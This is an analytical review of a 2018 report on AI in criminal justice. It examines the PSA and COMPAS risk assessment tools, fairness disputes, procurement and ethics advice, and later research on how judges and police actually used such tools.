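A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The 2018 report's two main examples are American, and outsiders can see much more of one than of the other.

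New Jersey uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. It became part of a 2017 reform that nearly abolished cash bail, a system in which poor defendants stay in jail because they can't pay. The tool has nine factors:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- earlier convictions for minor offences
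- earlier convictions for serious offences
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence of 14 days or more in custody

The point values are public. On the scale for missing court, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, one for an old missed court date, and two for a single recent missed date or four for more than one. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date gets four points, which a published table converts into a score of 4 out of 6. A second scale covers new crimes, and a separate flag covers violence. The judge receives a recommendation and can depart from it.

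Later evidence on the reform is fairly good. According to the state courts, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Defendants kept 89.4% of their court dates in 2017, compared with 92.7% in 2014, and the share charged with a new serious crime while awaiting trial rose from 12.7% to 13.7%. But nobody can say how much the tool contributed, because the state also introduced deadlines for trials, supervision after release, and detention without bail for the most dangerous defendants, and much of the fall in the jail population came before 2017. The executive summary of the 2018 report presents New Jersey as a case of AI neutralising human bias, but the figures do not support this. Black people made up 54% of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018, though far fewer people of every group were in jail in 2018.

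Dupont and his co-authors also named California as a state that had replaced cash bail with risk assessment. California's law making this change never took effect because voters rejected it in November 2020.

COMPAS, a product of the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe), calculates its scores with a secret formula. A Wisconsin judge consulted them before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see, and that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case rather than on the behaviour of similar people. The 2018 report mentions only that the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The more important ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which let judges consult COMPAS but not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing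 the scores to carry written warnings, including one about the formula's secrecy. The limit on how judges use the scores seems hard to enforce, since a judge may not know how much a score has influenced the sentence.

The report's claim that COMPAS predictions rest on about 137 questions is probably wrong. The claim comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that most of those questions assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the complaint that COMPAS uses "far more variables than needed" is much weaker. Equivant's answer is hard to verify because the formula is secret.

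Dressel and Farid's main result does not depend on that number. They paid untrained people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict who would be arrested again within two years. The descriptions gave each defendant's age, sex and criminal record. The participants' pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A simple model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time.

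However, the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin and colleagues (2020) reproduced the result with this feedback, but found that algorithms did better than people who didn't get it.

The 2018 report treats the 65% figure as a refutation of the company's own figure of 68%, but the two measure different things. The 65% is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that came true, while the 68% is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Both can be true of the same tool, and neither is impressive, because coin tosses would give 50% on the second measure. The report also repeats the company's claim that 68% meets a standard of "70% and higher" without pointing out that it falls short.

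The dispute over racial bias has a similar structure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe answered that similar shares of black and white defendants with a high score went on to reoffend, so the score meant about the same thing for both groups.

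Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 25 of 100 in another, and that a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend. In the second it flags 25, of whom 15 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, as Northpointe's standard requires. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 10 of 75 in the second (13%). When the groups' reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise all of these measures, so a court has to choose which kind of error matters more.

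It is debatable whether a points table like the PSA is AI. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) places simple statistical scores and deep neural networks on one continuum. That is reasonable for deciding which tools need testing, since a bad score can keep someone in jail however simple the arithmetic. It is less helpful for explaining what goes wrong. Researchers used past cases to build the PSA, but a clerk can calculate the score by hand. COMPAS is opaque because a company keeps it secret. Publishing it would largely solve that problem, but a deep learning system would still be opaque after publication.

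A risk assessment tool can mislead even when its formula is public. Moore and colleagues note that many tools give judges a label such as "high risk" instead of a probability, and that mock jurors greatly overestimated the danger these labels represented. Many tools also don't distinguish a likely arrest for a misdemeanour from one for a felony. A tool that is fair in one city may be biased in another, or go out of date when a new programme reduces reoffending, so Moore and colleagues recommend regular local audits. California already requires one every three years for pretrial tools.

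### Prisons, probation and parole

The preface of the 2018 report lists corrections officers among the four groups it will examine, and the executive summary says that chapter 5 covers "courts and corrections". The chapter is mainly about bail and sentencing. It mentions prison and parole only in passing, such as when it notes that risk scores in Virginia had changed who went to prison and who received a sentence in the community. This gap is strange because the "C" in COMPAS stands for "Correctional".

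According to the Council on Criminal Justice, American prisons use risk scores to decide where to house people and which programmes to offer them. Most of these tools predict reoffending after release, although some predict misconduct in prison, which seems more relevant to housing decisions. Probation and parole services use scores to set the level of supervision and the conditions of release. The First Step Act became law in the United States in December 2018, the month on the report's title page. It required a risk assessment system for federal prisoners, and the resulting tool, PATTERN, helps determine who can use earned credits to leave prison early.

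Prison and probation decisions get less scrutiny than bail or sentencing. A defendant in court usually has a lawyer who can dispute a score in front of a judge. A prison official choosing a cell block, or a probation officer deciding how often someone must report, generally holds no hearing, and the person concerned may never learn that a score influenced the decision.

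## The recommendations and how the report was received

Dupont and his co-authors made proposals for police forces in chapter 4, posed questions for courts in chapter 5, and in chapter 6 described four challenges for any agency: ethics, effectiveness, procurement and appropriation. They took most of this advice from other writers, whom they credited. Their own contribution was to apply it to criminal justice and to warn that officers and judges would decide for themselves what to do with AI tools.

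### Advice for police forces

The police proposals come from *Machine Learning Algorithms and Police Decision-Making* (2018), which Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Christine Rinik wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. They wanted codes of practice to limit how police forces test and use algorithms, and minimum standards on data protection, transparency and human rights. Every purchase contract would have to allow "retroactive deconstruction", taking an algorithm apart afterwards to see which factors led to a prediction. An oversight body, such as a board of practitioners, technical experts, academics and perhaps members of the public, would make sure forces met the standards.

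It is unclear how the board would do this, since the proposals only let it make recommendations. Chapter 4 describes the AI ethics board of Axon, an American maker of body cameras and Tasers, and notes that nobody could tell what effect it had. In 2019 Axon took its board's advice and kept facial recognition off its cameras. In 2022 it announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of the board had opposed even a trial. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid public criticism.

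The chapter also calls for "human-rights-by-design", a term from a 2018 article by Jon Penney and colleagues about companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Designers would put the people affected first at every stage, from the first plans to later improvements, and would not presume that the machine is right. Dupont and his co-authors gave no procedure for this. Their closest example was Ontario's casinos, where people with a gambling addiction can put themselves on a list, and staff politely ask them to leave if a camera recognises them. These gamblers have consented and a mistake does little harm, neither of which is true of a police watchlist. The casino cameras also scan visitors who are not on the list.

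### Advice for courts

In Chapter 5, Dupont and his co-authors asked whether a risk assessment tool predicts better than the judges it would advise. They pointed out that nobody had good figures for judges, such as how often the people they release miss their trials. They argued that courts should not use the tools beyond a defined trial period without such figures. The comparison is harder than they suggested, because courts can see when a released defendant disappears but can't find out whether a jailed defendant would have come back.

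They also asked whether other countries needed the tools at all. The PSA was a response to American cash bail, and a country without cash bail might create a problem by importing the tool. Chapter 4 is less careful, since it applies advice written for British police to every jurisdiction.

The chapter recommends that courts determined to use risk scores treat them as only one part of advisory guidelines. Reports should include figures on groups that are over-represented in the system, to show judges that a high score may reflect discrimination. Everyone who handles the scores needs training in how the tool works and where it fails. The chapter's model was Virginia, based on a favourable account by the director of the state's own sentencing commission. According to that account, Virginia had tested its tool in a pilot, paid attention to independent evaluation, and gave both sides at least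 a week to review the risk report.

### Ethics

Dupont and his co-authors called ethics the central challenge. They did not write a code of their own but compared five that already existed.

| Framework | Year | Who took part | One of its principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL, the French data protection authority | 2017 | 3,000 people in 45 debates | Continued vigilance |
| Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | 2017 | A committee of 12, including a science fiction writer | AI must itself follow the guidelines |
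| House of Lords committee, UK | 2018 | 57 experts | No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | 2018 | Several hundred people | Minimise the risks of misuse |
| Montréal Declaration | 2018 | More than 500 citizens and experts | Democratic participation |

They concluded that all five emphasise transparency, privacy, accountability and benefits to individuals and society, but in their own summary the French entry lists only fairness and vigilance, and the IEEE entry does not mention privacy.

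They conceded that most of the principles might seem too abstract, and that two problems specific to criminal justice had not yet been discussed. Offenders could exploit openness, as when a fraudster learns what to avoid from a published rule for spotting suspicious payments. The rights of offenders can also conflict with those of victims. The authors then suggested that these concerns might be "slightly premature", because AI might not predict well enough for them to matter. That makes some sense for the first problem, since there is little point in evading a system that doesn't work, but none for the second, because a bad prediction can still keep someone in prison or lead to the release of someone who attacks again.

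### Effectiveness

The argument about effectiveness follows *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), in which the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten weaknesses of the method. Deep learning had succeeded mainly in fields with plenty of well-labelled data, such as speech, images and games. Criminal justice agencies have little data on rare crimes, and their records describe people who adapt their behaviour.

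Suppose a system learns that burglars in one district break in on weekday afternoons, and the police send patrols at those hours. If the burglars switch to evenings, the system's predictions will be wrong, and collecting more of the old records would not correct them. Go is much easier in this respect because its rules stay the same however well the machine plays.

Dupont and his co-authors discussed all ten of Marcus's points, including opacity, the confusion of correlation with cause, and fragility (in one experiment, changing a single pixel made a system mistake a horse for a frog). They added that police forces and courts often run decades-old computer systems, which makes new software hard to install.

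The report applies some of Marcus's points about deep learning poorly. His complaint about "hierarchical structure" was largely about language, where phrases sit inside other phrases. The report takes it to mean that deep learning treats all variables as equal and so cannot let an important legal factor override the rest, although a network can give one variable far more weight than another. The report also cites PredPol's earthquake model as an example of deep learning failing to use existing knowledge, but the model was not deep learning, and chapter 4 explains that the company based it on three patterns in offenders' behaviour.

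Parts of Marcus's list are also dated. Language models can now pick up a new task from a few examples and draw open-ended inferences from text, two things he thought deep learning did badly. The objection about unstable settings holds up better because it concerns crime and policing as much as the software.

The authors advised readers to distrust marketing. They cited a *Guardian* investigation of "pseudo-AI", in which companies sold services as automated but quietly hired people in developing countries to do the work by hand.

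### Procurement

Companies that sell AI want to keep their methods secret, while public agencies have to account for their decisions. Northpointe's refusal to let defendants and journalists examine the COMPAS formula was the report's main example of this conflict. Dupont and his co-authors thought that an agency should insist on transparency before it signs a contract, while it can still set conditions. Most of their checklist comes from a 2018 article by Gretchen Greene, whose title includes the phrase "never trust a used algorithm salesman".

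The agency should be able to inspect the source code, the training data and the variables the system uses, because each can have different faults. A system with sound code can still learn from biased police records. A parole tool might use variables that stand in for race or income, such as musical taste or the apps on someone's phone. The authors recognised that reading a deep learning system's code may not explain a particular result, but thought it would still reduce unforeseen bias.

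Before using the system, the agency should also assess how errors would affect defendants, victims and staff, and audit the security of every company bidding for the contract. An intruder could steal the personal data or corrupt it to change a prediction. The contract should settle who owns a model that keeps learning from the agency's data, what the system will cost over its lifetime, and what warranty covers its failures. Greene also recommended a test period with agreed measures of success.

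The checklist is the most usable part of the chapter, but it provides access to a tool only for the agency, not for defendants. A prison service could inspect a tool thoroughly and still tell a prisoner nothing about it. The authors were also less sceptical than usual about software marketed as detecting bias automatically. They predicted that such products would be "particularly useful" in criminal justice, and their source for one of them was IBM's own website.

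### Appropriation

Up to this point, the chapter assumed that staff would use a tool as its designers and their own managers intended. Dupont and his co-authors called this assumption "a sociological fiction". Officers, analysts, judges and parole officers may fit a new system into old routines so that little changes, or find uses for it that nobody planned. Some will resist or sabotage it. The authors quoted Peter Manning, who wrote in *The Technology of Policing* (2008) that "whatever technology increases the officer's sense of efficacy will be used and modified" and that officers avoid, misuse or break the rest.

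This is also why the four challenges amplify one another. The report asserts this connection more than it explains it, but a hypothetical case can illustrate it. A police force buys a forecasting tool under a contract that keeps the algorithm secret. Nobody can check whether the training data are biased or find out why the forecasts are poor. Patrol officers stop trusting the forecasts and fill in their reports carelessly, and the next version of the tool is trained on those reports. A better contract would have helped with all four problems.

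The final recommendation is to fund ethnographic studies, in which researchers spend long periods watching people at work. The two models were Manning's book and Richard Ericson and Kevin Haggerty's *Policing the Risk Society* (1997). Interviews and accuracy tests can miss what an observer would see, such as a probation officer who changes an answer to get the score he thinks is right. Ethnographic studies are slow, depend on the agency's permission, and can't establish how common a practice is or whether a tool reduces crime. But they suit the authors' question of how people and software would work together from day to day.

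### What judges and officers did with the advice

Later research largely supports the report on appropriation. Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that even this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

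In Virginia, the report's model, the sentencing commission's director had said that judges relied substantially on the risk scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high-scoring defendants got longer sentences because of the scores and low-scoring defendants got shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. This leniency may have been justified, because many judges think that young people are less to blame for what they do, and the scores measure only the chance of reoffending.

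Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin did the kind of fieldwork the report recommended, in a large American police department and a criminal court. Both had published earlier findings in 2017, before the report came out. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), they described officers and legal professionals who feared that the software would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. Some dragged their feet, and others obscured the data. Brayne and Christin concluded that the tools moved people's discretion to places where outsiders were less likely to notice it, rather than removing it. That is more worrying than what Dupont and his co-authors expected, which was that AI might simply prove less disruptive than promised.

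In the RAND study *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) gave a kinder explanation of judges' caution. They found that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice in order to protect due process. The Kentucky results suggest that habit also plays a part. Research has also spread to other professions, and *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) is about the analysts who work out whether the same offender committed several crimes.

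### A Canadian rule on buying AI

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows that a government can require from sellers much of what the report recommended. It took effect on 1 April 2019 and covers systems that federal departments have developed or bought since 1 April 2020. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to the harm it could do. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a human make the final decision. When a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court cases. People affected by a decision are entitled to an explanation.

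The directive applies to administrative decisions by federal bodies, not to a judge's sentence or a city police force's choice of software, the cases that mattered most to Dupont and his co-authors. Their report can hardly have inspired the directive, which took effect more than seven months before the report went online.

The United States has made more progress in counting its government's AI systems than in explaining how they work. In 2018 the authors knew of only one country-wide assessment, a New Zealand survey of 14 agencies, ten of which combined in-house development with outside expertise. By December 2024, American federal agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI. But Warren and colleagues cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found that they do not disclose how their systems work and struggle to prevent bias.

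Their own recommendations fill the gap in the 2018 checklist. Courts would have to disclose in their findings when AI had informed a decision, and defence lawyers would get full access to the tool and its reasoning. The rules would also depend on the stakes, with strict testing for software that affects someone's liberty and lighter requirements for software that schedules hearings. The 2018 chapter makes no such distinction, so a small court that followed all its advice might spend more on checking a scheduling program than on the program itself.

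### Reception and public use

There are no known published reviews or detailed criticisms of the report, and no known sign that a Canadian or Korean public body has acted on it. The university notices that praise it are publicity.

One possible reason is that research in the field, which Dupont had found scarce in 2018, soon became plentiful. Campedelli describes an explosion of publications on machine learning in criminology since about 2020, including in the discipline's mainstream journals. He refers readers to later journal articles by Caldwell and colleagues and by Blauth and colleagues on criminal uses of AI.

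Canadian institutions have taken up the same questions. Citizen Lab's *Algorithmic Policing in Canada Explained* (2020) reported that several police forces had begun to use, buy, develop or test algorithmic policing tools. *Professor Karim Benyekhlef and Mr. Gabriel Lefebvre sign the article* (2024), a notice about a study of predictive policing in Canada, reported that more than three years later the tools still did not seem widespread, though police were clearly interested. The Commission du droit de l'Ontario (2025), the province's law reform body, has brought together police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts for a project on AI in criminal justice. Its topics include risk assessment at bail and sentencing, lawsuits over AI, and institutions' capacity to manage it. These topics overlap considerably with those of the 2018 report, but anyone who studied the subject would probably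 arrive at a similar list.

Oswald, whose proposals the report had borrowed, went on to lead a British research project called PROBabLE Futures. Its interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), covers AI across the whole criminal justice system, not just in policing.

The Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, which commissioned the 2018 report, held a seminar on the subject in Seoul in November 2025. The seminar's handbook is titled *첨단기술과 형사사법의 미래* (2025), or "Advanced Technologies and the Future of Criminal Justice". Much of the discussion was about criminal law. One speaker proposed heavier sentences for people who commit fraud with AI, much as the law punishes an attacker more severely for using a knife. Another asked whether police could wear smart glasses with facial recognition under an amended policing law or would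 need a special law on biometric data. The same speaker asked what controls would prevent abuse, a question close to the advice in chapter 4.

Dupont and four colleagues, including Amicelle, also examined the future of police work in *Rapport de recherche sur l'avenir du travail policier*. They wrote it for the Montréal police union, whose members are among the people who would use, adapt or sabotage the tools. The study is undated, so it cannot show whether his views have changed since 2018.
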